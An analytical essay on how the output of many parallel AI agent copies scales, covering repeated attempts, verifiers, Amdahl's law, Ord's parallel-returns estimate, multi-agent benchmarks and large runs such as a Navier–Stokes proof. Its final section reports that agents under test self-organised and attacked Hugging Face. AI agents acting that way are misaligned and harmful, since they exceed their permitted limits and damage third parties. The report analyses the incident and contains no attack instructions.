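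| Attempts | p = 0.3 | p = 0.001 | p = 0 | Average, if a third of the problems are of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 would add only four points on average, and going from 100 to 10,000 would add another 30. At 100 attempts, the copies have solved the easy problems but few of the hard ones, so a laboratory that stopped there might wrongly conclude that more copies were useless. Attempts beyond 10,000 add nothing.

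A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so p is rarely exactly zero, though in practice it may as well be. If p is one in 10^15, 100 million copies each making one attempt an hour would need more than a thousand years to make 10^15 attempts.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that real models' coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from real software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%. Both the model and the record are long out of date, but the way coverage grew is still informative.

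If every problem had had the same 15.9% chance, five attempts would have been enough to pass 56%, and 250 would have solved practically everything. The problems must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty, as in the last column of the table. Brown and colleagues found that an exponentiated power law often describes the curve. In its simplest form this is

$$\text{coverage} \approx e^{-a N^{-b}}$$

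where a and b are positive constants. A curve of this kind through the two published figures has a ≈ 1.84 and b ≈ 0.21, and reaches about 76% at 10,000 attempts. So 40 times as many attempts would add about 20 points. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and this one eventually approaches 100%, which is impossible if the model can never solve some of the problems.

The gain from each added copy can also shrink much earlier. In the 2026 experiments in which copies of Qwen worked alone, the first 20 copies produced most of the gain from about 100.

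### Finding the right answer among the attempts

Higher coverage helps a laboratory only if it can recognise a success. Brown and colleagues note that higher coverage leads directly to better results in coding and formal proofs, where a program can check the answers. But even a good verifier makes mistakes, which matter more when right answers are rare.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, and also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are right is

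$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 30% of attempts are right, about 98% of the answers it accepts will be right, but if only 0.1% of attempts are right, that falls to about 9%. Running more copies doesn't change these percentages. After 100,000 attempts at the harder problem, a laboratory would have about 100 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones that had all passed the same check. To separate them, it needs a better verifier, or a second one that makes different mistakes.

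People can check the copies' attempts, but they are slow. If a specialist needs half an hour per attempt, checking 1,000 attempts takes 500 hours, however cheap the copies are. In a cost model from the Effective Altruism Forum post *On economics of ASI agents*, human checking makes up most of the total cost, so changes in the price of computing matter little for some important milestones. This is only a model, but its conclusion seems right for fields such as history or strategy, which have no equivalent of a proof checker.

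Where checking is automatic, cheaper computing could make a large difference. Genewein and colleagues think the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for one attempt today would pay for about a million in ten years. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, that budget would then give it about a 65% chance of success, without any improvement in the model.

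### Checking along the way

A search is far easier if the verifier can check parts of an answer. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a copy gets each step right with probability 0.1. A copy that attempts the whole proof at once succeeds, on average, once in 10 billion tries. But if the verifier can check single steps, 100 copies can all try the first step, share a version that works, and then all try the second. At least one copy succeeds at any given step 99.997% of the time, so the group almost certainly has the proof after ten rounds.

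That is 1,000 short attempts instead of billions of long ones. Most of the reduction comes from the checks, because a single copy that retried each step until it succeeded would also finish, after about 100 short attempts on average. Using the other 99 copies produces the proof sooner.

Groups may be best suited to long tasks where progress can be checked along the way. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that researchers at Microsoft and UC Berkeley found the largest benefits from teams of agents on such tasks.

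Without such checks, splitting up a long job can make failure more likely. The model in *On economics of ASI agents* assumes that an agent is most likely to fail early in a task and becomes more reliable as it continues. If four agents each do a quarter of the job in turn, there are four risky starts. Under one standard formula for such failures, a job that one agent completes 60% of the time might succeed only 36% of the time when split among four. The post concludes that a single agent that keeps retrying does better.

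Starting each new copy from the saved state of an experienced one might avoid some of this risk. That would help if agents fail early because they don't yet know the material, but not if they fail because some tasks are beyond them.

### The part that nobody can divide

Suppose a program would take one copy 100 hours to write. The first five hours go into a design, which must be finished before the rest of the work can start. The copies can then divide the remaining 95 hours of work however they like. Ten copies finish in 14.5 hours, 6.9 times as fast as one.

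The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, N workers speed up the job by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N}$$

With s at 5%, 100 copies are 16.8 times as fast as one, and 1,000 are 19.6 times as fast. No number of copies can be 20 times as fast, because the design alone takes five hours. Nineteen copies are 10 times as fast, which is half of that limit.

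The limit is less severe if the laboratory uses its extra copies for a bigger job. A program that needs the same five hours of design but 950 hours of other work has a maximum speed-up of 191. Amdahl's law therefore restricts a laboratory much less when it has a lot of work to do than when it needs one particular result quickly.

Some jobs take several rounds of work that must be done in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers at a robot factory trying to lower the cost of making each robot. They have to find a possible improvement, put it into practice and test it, probably several times. The factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers join. A good simulator of the production line would help, because engineers could then test many changes at once.

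Copies that work in parallel also have to keep track of each other, and a simple model shows what this can do to output. Suppose each copy spends a fraction c of its time following each teammate's work. The group then produces as much as

$$N\,[1-c\,(N-1)]$$

copies that didn't have to follow anyone. If c is 0.1%, output peaks at about 500 copies, which do the work of 250. A group of 1,001 does nothing but read.

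A group of 1,001 copies can avoid spending all its time on coordination by organizing as a hierarchy. With one coordinator for every ten workers, one senior coordinator for every ten coordinators, and so on, 10,000 workers need 1,111 coordinators, or about 11% more copies, and no copy deals with more than 11 others. But coordinators pass on only summaries, so one copy's discovery may never reach another copy that needs it.

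### One number for all the losses

Economists who study growth often put the losses from working in parallel into a single number. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, new ideas appear at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}$$

where A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The other exponent, λ, is the one that matters for copies. It is the parallel-returns exponent, and economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. If it is 0, extra researchers add nothing.

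Research loses more to duplication than manufacturing does. Two identical robots are worth about twice as much as one, but as Trammell points out, a second copy of the same blueprint is mostly worthless. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI each choose one of 1,000 equally promising leads at random. On average they will follow only about 632 leads, because some copies will choose the same ones. A shared list of the leads already taken would prevent this. Without one, copies that all prefer the same few leads will cover far fewer than 632.

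Trammell sees this similarity as a severe limitation of present models. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects the limitation to be temporary, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains, so AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones.

### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated λ for groups of AI agents in his 2026 post *Swarm Scaling*. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI says the model has an "ultra" setting in which several agents work in parallel to finish complex tasks faster.

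Ord's method is to ask how many tokens a group needs to match the performance of one agent. As Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475*, a group of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent, so each member needed only half as many. Since the four run at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. If N copies working for a time t achieve as much as one copy working for N^λ × t, this means that

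$$4^{\lambda}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ord's full range is 0.5 to 0.7. Understanding AI quotes him as calling this "very much in line" with economists' estimates for human teams. At 0.7, four copies would need 38% of the time one copy needs and about 1.5 times the tokens.

The same rule gives the following figures for larger groups. Everything beyond the first few rows is extrapolation.

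| Copies | Pace compared with one copy | Total computing for the same work, compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2–2.6 times | 1.5–2 times |
| 10 | 3–5 times | 2–3 times |
| 100 | 10–25 times | 4–10 times |
| 10,000 | 100–630 times | 16–100 times |
| 100 million | 10,000–400,000 times | 250–10,000 times |

Each added copy contributes less than the one before. In a group of 10,000, one more copy adds between 0.5% and 4.4% of what the first copy contributed. But as long as λ stays the same, every doubling still raises the group's pace by 41% to 62%, however large the group is. In voting with a fixed correlation, a few copies get most of the benefit that any number could, but when copies search or divide the work, ten would reach at most about 3% of the pace of 10,000.

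λ does reduce the lead that 100 million copies would have over human experts. In one year they would do more than 300 times as much work as 30,000 experts do in ten years, if one simply adds up the hours. If the experts and the copies are equally capable and both lose efficiency with the same λ, the lead falls to between 6 and 29 times. That is still a lead, but it is no longer so large that one could ignore how capable each copy is.

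Some people worry that AI might soon design better AI in an ever faster loop, often called an intelligence explosion. Clark quotes Ord as saying he had hoped for a lower λ because it would have made such an explosion less likely.

### More effort and harder problems

The last column of the table matters for a fair comparison. When λ is below 1 and the amount of computing is the same, one copy that runs 10,000 times as long always does more than 10,000 copies that each run once. Ord therefore thinks groups are mainly useful to people in a hurry.

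The rule assumes that a single copy can keep working productively for that long. GPT-5.6 Sol can hold about a million tokens in its context, and after that the system has to compress what came before. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord accepts that his analysis left this out and guesses that a single agent would gain somewhat less from extra tokens beyond that point. A group spreads its tokens over many contexts, so on very long jobs it may do better relative to a single copy than λ implies.

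The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical about large groups. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that extra agents help a good deal with speed but much less with harder problems. He compares several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as the square root of the input, doubling it takes four times the input. If output grows as the input to the power of 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times the input. If returns are logarithmic, every tenfold increase in input adds a fixed amount of output. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to returns that are logarithmic or worse.

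This is compatible with Ord's estimate, because Ord's λ measures how much single-agent effort a group is worth, while Naam is interested in how much better the results get. Suppose a score on some test rises by five points each time a single agent uses ten times as many tokens. By Ord's estimate, ten thousand copies are worth 100 to 630 times the effort of one, which would raise the score by 10 to 14 points.

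The right measure depends on what the laboratory wants. If it wants to clear a backlog of 50,000 routine bugs, effort is close to the right measure. The score is a better guide for a problem at the edge of what the model can do, where the sceptics have a much stronger case.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume that extra researchers help far more than Ord's range implies. As Naam describes it, doubling the number of researchers in a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson doubles the number of papers, which is a λ of 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour speeds up software improvement about 2.6 times, an exponent of about 1.4. For that to happen, researchers would have to help each other more than they get in each other's way. This could happen, but the measurements from AI groups so far don't suggest it.

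### How far the estimate stretches

Ord's comparison of four copies with one may not extend to 10,000 copies, because it also fits a much less favourable explanation. Suppose every copy has to do the same third of the job, such as reading the instructions and the existing code, and the group divides up only the other two-thirds. Four copies would then each do half of the original work (a third plus a sixth) and together do twice the original work, which matches Ord's figures. But on this explanation, no number of copies could be more than three times as fast as one, whereas a λ of 0.5 would make 10,000 copies 100 times as fast.

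Tests of larger groups can distinguish between such explanations. Understanding AI reports that with two hours to work, 100 of Anthropic's agents did far better than 30, although the biggest improvement came between one agent and ten. The gain from 30 to 100 doesn't fit a limit as low as three.

Some tasks have a best group size, so a fixed λ can't describe how their output grows. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had agents guess a national flag when each could see only part of it. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article from a Croatian technology site, reports that 16 agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses. The game ended when 85% of the agents agreed for three rounds in a row, so a divided group could have plenty of evidence and still fail. The task is artificial,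 and anyone who could collect all the pieces in one place would have little need for a discussion.

λ could also rise. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, has said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and worked worse when messages from other agents interrupted them. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes the common alternative, in which developers fix each agent's role in advance. Agents that can reorganise themselves when a plan fails should waste less effort, so a λ measured on 2026 models may soon be too low.

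Trammell doubts that any constant λ can be right for very large groups. He proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide, coordinate and combine their work. This technology includes simulators and software for running teams of agents. At any given time it can support only a limited number of researchers, and adding more doesn't increase effective effort until the technology improves.

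Replacing human researchers with AI could raise this ceiling a lot all at once, because new copies can start with the same context and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks progress after that jump might depend on how fast the ceiling keeps rising. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly, an intelligence explosion could come later, or progress could get faster without accelerating indefinitely.

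He says that researchers have barely studied the question, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show whether the tools change the point at which extra agents stop helping. The time needs to be fixed because a group that works for longer will also run into harder problems, and the effect of those problems could easily be mistaken for the effect of group size.

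### Waiting for experiments

More copies can't make a two-year drug trial finish in a week. AI research has similar delays, because each stage of a training run starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Trammell notes that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a single experiment.

A laboratory also can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many even to store. The laboratory has to run some experiments first and use what it learns to choose the next ones.

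Equipment is another limit. Clark quotes a prediction from a Google DeepMind paper that physical resources and testing will hold back AI scientists, rather than a lack of promising ideas. The paper recommends a market to match proposed experiments with scarce laboratory resources. If 10,000 copies propose ten experiments each and the laboratory has room for only 50, the copies would do better to work out which 50 are worth running than to propose more.

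AI research already shows signs of this gap. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. These figures don't measure λ, because many of the tokens may have gone to other work, and the extra thinking may have led to better experiments rather than more of them. But they are a reason not to treat the amount of AI activity as a measure of progress.

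Noam Brown doesn't expect groups of agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he told an interviewer that he couldn't rule out a threefold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, if a third of research time goes into waiting for experiments, no number of copies could speed up the work more than threefold. To exceed that limit, the copies would have to learn as much from fewer or shorter experiments, for example by building a simulator that replaces most of them.

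## What large groups of AI agents have achieved

In 2026 AI companies began to run hundreds or thousands of agents on a single project. The results that made the news have no control group, because nobody also gave the same project to ten agents. Researchers have run controlled comparisons, but mostly between one agent and a few.

When 10,000 agents succeed at a task, they may have done it faster than ten agents would, done it better, or done something ten agents could not do. A new capability would be the strongest evidence for large numbers, but it is hard to demonstrate, because ten agents might have succeeded with more time.

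### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

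In some teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In others, a coordinator divided up the task and checked the agents' work. The table shows scores averaged over the models. I calculated the figures marked "about" from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
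| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Other teams had no coordinator and discussed the task among themselves. These teams did best on the office tasks (66.4%) and the web research (34.7%).

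The finance questions suited teams because each question had parts that don't depend on each other. To assess a merger, one agent can follow the news about regulators while another reads the company's filings and a third works out the effect on its operations. The coordinator then combines the findings. A single agent had to work through these subjects one at a time and covered them less thoroughly.

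In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks of diorite in a grid and crafts the wall. The teams of agents split even this into separate jobs. One agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the agent that crafted the wall was necessary. Messaging each other took effort that a single agent could have put into the task.

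Working in a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all tasks and team types. This average means little, because the effects ranged from −70% to +81% and a few more finance questions would have made it positive.

The separate agents' poor results are consistent with the finding that coverage rises with more attempts, because nobody picked out their best answers and each agent had only part of the budget. Kim and colleagues report that working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

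Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. If so, teams would become less useful as models improve. But the threshold is very imprecise, because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that they could not distinguish from zero. The office tasks also don't fit it, since a single agent already scored 62.9% on them and the teams that held discussions still did better. Their full formula was more useful, and correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they had left out when fitting it.

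The comparison may also have favored teams more than the equal step limits suggest, because the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents, by Kim and colleagues' measure of overhead. Some of these tokens went to duplicated work. Kim and colleagues report redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50 in teams, although they define it in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents performed and in another as the similarity of the agents' texts.

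Four agents are too few to show what thousands could do. Training models to work together might reduce the time teams waste, but it would help little with a task like making the diorite wall, because the work can't be divided.

### More agents or more time

If λ is below 1, one copy that keeps working should do better than several copies that split the same amount of computing. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* includes a test in which the single agent did worse. Each setup had 12 agent-hours for a machine-learning task called Graph Node Classification. One agent working for 12 hours scored 52.7 on average, a team of two working for six hours scored 57.4, and the better of two separate agents scored 57.6.

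A second attempt therefore helped a lot, while communication added nothing. The agents that worked for 12 hours had already reached 52.0 after six, so the last six hours added only 0.7 points. Perhaps they kept refining a poor approach when starting again would have worked better. If so, a laboratory could get the same benefit from one copy by restarting it after six hours and keeping the better result, though this would take twice as long.

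The researchers took the six-hour scores from the 12-hour agents at the halfway point, rather than running separate six-hour experiments. An agent given only six hours might pace itself differently. With a budget of 120 agent-hours, the best of ten teams of two scored 75.5, compared with 71.4 for the best of the separate agents. That lead is uncertain because one lucky team could produce it. When the researchers fitted bell curves to the scores, the separate agents came out slightly ahead, 71.6 to 69.8.

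Teams also gained no clear advantage on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes a method that improves agents by trial and error without changing the model's weights. The method raised a single agent's success rate by 9.7 percentage points and a three-role team's by 11.2 points. The difference is two tasks out of 134, which could easily be chance. When the researchers let the team use two to three times as much computing, the team and the single agent each succeeded on 73.9% of the tasks.

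Teams had a clearer advantage in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), where teams with an average of four to five workers beat solo agents on a programming test called ProgramBench. The teams cost more to run and took longer. A solo agent used its tools about 20 times and a team at least 44 times, so the extra work may explain the better results. The teams gained most on the easier tasks, but one would expect the largest gains on the hard ones if their main advantage were solving problems that a single agent can't.

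*Avalon-M1* instead gave a single agent and an organisation of agents the same amount of time. The organisation was led by a "CEO" agent that could hire up to eight others. Each side had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research tasks from a set called DRACO, after which the CEO had no time limit for writing the report. The organisation did worse than the single agent when they had three minutes, probably because planning and hiring took up too much of that time, but better when they had five or more. With eight hires it could do several times as much research in the same period, so this result is evidence that the organisation was faster, not that it used computing more efficiently.

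The advantage of a group can also be small. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.6% with several agents and 83.7% with the best single-agent set-up, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

### From ten agents to a hundred

None of these comparisons tests whether many copies achieve more than a few, because even the larger groups were small. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, in groups of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. The largest improvement came between one agent and ten. The group of 100 had a big lead after two hours, but according to Understanding AI, the groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time.

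This is the most relevant controlled result so far, and it suggests that the extra 90 agents mainly made the work faster. Ten agents would need 20 hours to use the 200 agent-hours that a hundred agents use in two. If the ten caught up sooner, they also used less computing. The result might differ on a harder task that kept a hundred agents busy for weeks.

Anthropic can run a very large number of copies of its own models, so its research should benefit early if numbers alone are enough to make a group of AIs more powerful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of development speed from AI. This is only weak evidence against the power of large groups, because research also has to wait for experiments and Anthropic's staff may not have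 organised the copies as well as they could.

Adding agents can slow a project down. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens groups of agents used to develop applications. If a job divided perfectly, doubling the agents would halve the tokens each one used and leave the total unchanged. In the experiments, the total rose as the group grew. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as each agent had more to read and write. Because agents work at the same time, a group much larger than eight would probably finish later as well as cost more.

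The title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A laboratory could probably raise the best group size above eight by choosing a larger project or limiting which agents talk to each other. The paper stresses that scaling depends on how the agents' interactions are organised as well as how many agents there are.

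### A task that only the team finished

According to Understanding AI, scientists at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found in a paper released on 17 September 2026 that teams of agents scored higher than individual agents on some tests, even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished.

If a single agent could not have finished that task in any amount of time, the team had gained a new capability. But the agent may have failed because its context filled up, which a team avoids by spreading the work over several contexts. In that case, copies running one at a time might also succeed if each left good notes for the next.

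The agent could also have failed because it never noticed a mistake that a teammate would have caught. If so, a second copy told to look for mistakes might be enough. Neither explanation requires a large group. The result is good evidence that a single agent can be a poor way to do a long task, but it doesn't show that 10,000 copies can do things that ten can't. Understanding AI also cautions that the result comes from a few examples and may not generalise.

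### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for determining whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions always stay smooth. TechSpot explains that they could instead develop a singularity, a point where the mathematical model breaks down. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had previously solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

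On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that a singularity can form in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship, and said the effort had begun on 1 September.

Genewein and colleagues describe the result more precisely as a proof for the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. A forced example doesn't settle the case without a force. However, it could still win the prize, because the Clay institute's official statement of the problem allows a suitably smooth force in a proof that solutions can break down.

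OpenAI published the proof together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This is strong evidence that the reasoning is valid. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the Clay institute's problem, because a perfect proof of a slightly different statement would not solve it. The institute's rules also require a wait of at least two years after publication, so it can't award the prize before September 2028. Smithsonian Magazine reported that AI "may have solved" the problem.

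Credit for the proof is also disputed. Smithsonian Magazine reports that two human scientists were working on the problem when OpenAI assigned its agents to it, and Axios reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. If the agents benefited from other people's ideas, the run is weaker evidence of what a group of copies can discover, though this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

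noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a company blog post, gives the figures OpenAI announced for the run: about 10,000 agents at once, 88 hours to reach a solution, another 17 hours to write the Lean version, and 130 billion tokens of output. That is an average of 13 million tokens per agent. One agent writing at the same pace would need about a hundred years to produce as much text.

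A smaller group would not have to produce as much, though, because it would duplicate less work. If Ord's range for λ held up to 10,000 agents, a group of 1,000 would have needed 12 to 18 days, and a single agent between one and six years. These estimates extrapolate from groups of four and assume that a single agent can work productively for years. If they are anywhere near right, the larger group's main advantage was giving OpenAI an answer in under four days.

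OpenAI's Noam Brown takes a similar view. He said in a podcast interview that he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. He said 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried it because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Asked how much the method mattered, he replied, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", and gave most of the credit to the model itself.

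Brown's opinion deserves some weight, because much of his recent work is on groups of agents and he has little obvious reason to play them down. But OpenAI benefits from advertising how strong its models are. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret. The group might never have found the proof without the stronger model, which might have needed a year or more on its own. If both were necessary to get the result in a week, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

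TechSpot reports that groups of agents tried different approaches, much like the partly connected teams that did well in Derex and Boyd's experiment. If the proof depended on an unusual approach that few copies would try, the large number of attempts may have mattered more than Brown suggests. OpenAI could look for evidence of this by counting how many groups found the key idea independently. If dozens did, far fewer agents would probably have been enough.

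For now, the run shows that a very large group of copies can work on one hard problem for several days without hindering each other so much that they cannot make progress, but it does not show that a small group of the same model would have failed.

### Half a million lines of code

Software projects are easier work for a large group. Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript, has about 500,000 lines of code. Genewein and colleagues cite a report by its creator, Jarred Sumner, on using AI to translate all of it from the programming language Zig into Rust in under two weeks. Sumner reportedly used about 50 workflows, procedures that guide agents through a series of steps.

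A translation like this has nearly everything that makes parallel work effective. The old program defines what the new one should do, so there is little to design. Agents can translate different files at the same time and test whether the new version behaves like the old one. The parts still have to fit together, but the agents can see how they connect in the old program.

The port is a good example of how fast a large group of agents can work. Finishing in two weeks meant translating more than 35,000 lines a day. Sumner did not run a second port with one or two agents, but there is little reason to think they would have failed given more time. Most files in a translation are ordinary work for a good programmer, and the difficulty comes mainly from the number of files.

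Genewein and colleagues list other results made up of many separate pieces. In one run, AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean versions. In another, it found and checked nearly a thousand security weaknesses in Linux and drafted fixes for them. Large numbers of agents are useful for work like this, provided that a proof checker or a test can sort good results from bad ones.

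### Agents that divided the work themselves

Sumner's agents had workflows to follow, but groups of agents can also organise themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which the AI evaluation organisation METR published in August 2026.

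Understanding AI reports that the agents formed teams and divided up the work without anyone telling them to. A group of 10,000 copies would be much less useful if people had to plan every job in advance. Organizing work this way also goes well beyond agreeing on a letter or a word, which was all that copies had to do in the conformity experiments. OpenAI trains some models alongside other agents, which probably helped.

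The number of messages was modest for such a large group, at fewer than 60 per agent, although 1,200 agents form more than 700,000 pairs. Agents that post to a shared board don't need to write to each teammate separately, so the number of messages they write can grow much more slowly than the number of pairs. But if every agent had read every message, the group would have done more than 80 million readings.

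The incident is poor evidence about the value of a larger group, because nobody planned it as an experiment and there is no smaller group to compare it with. Ten agents might have organised themselves just as well, or might have had less reason to organise. The incident does suggest that copies in a large group may not all behave alike. Understanding AI describes the agents as mostly clones, yet about 500 of the 1,200 did not take part in the attack. Those 500 may have had different information in their contexts or been busy with something else.
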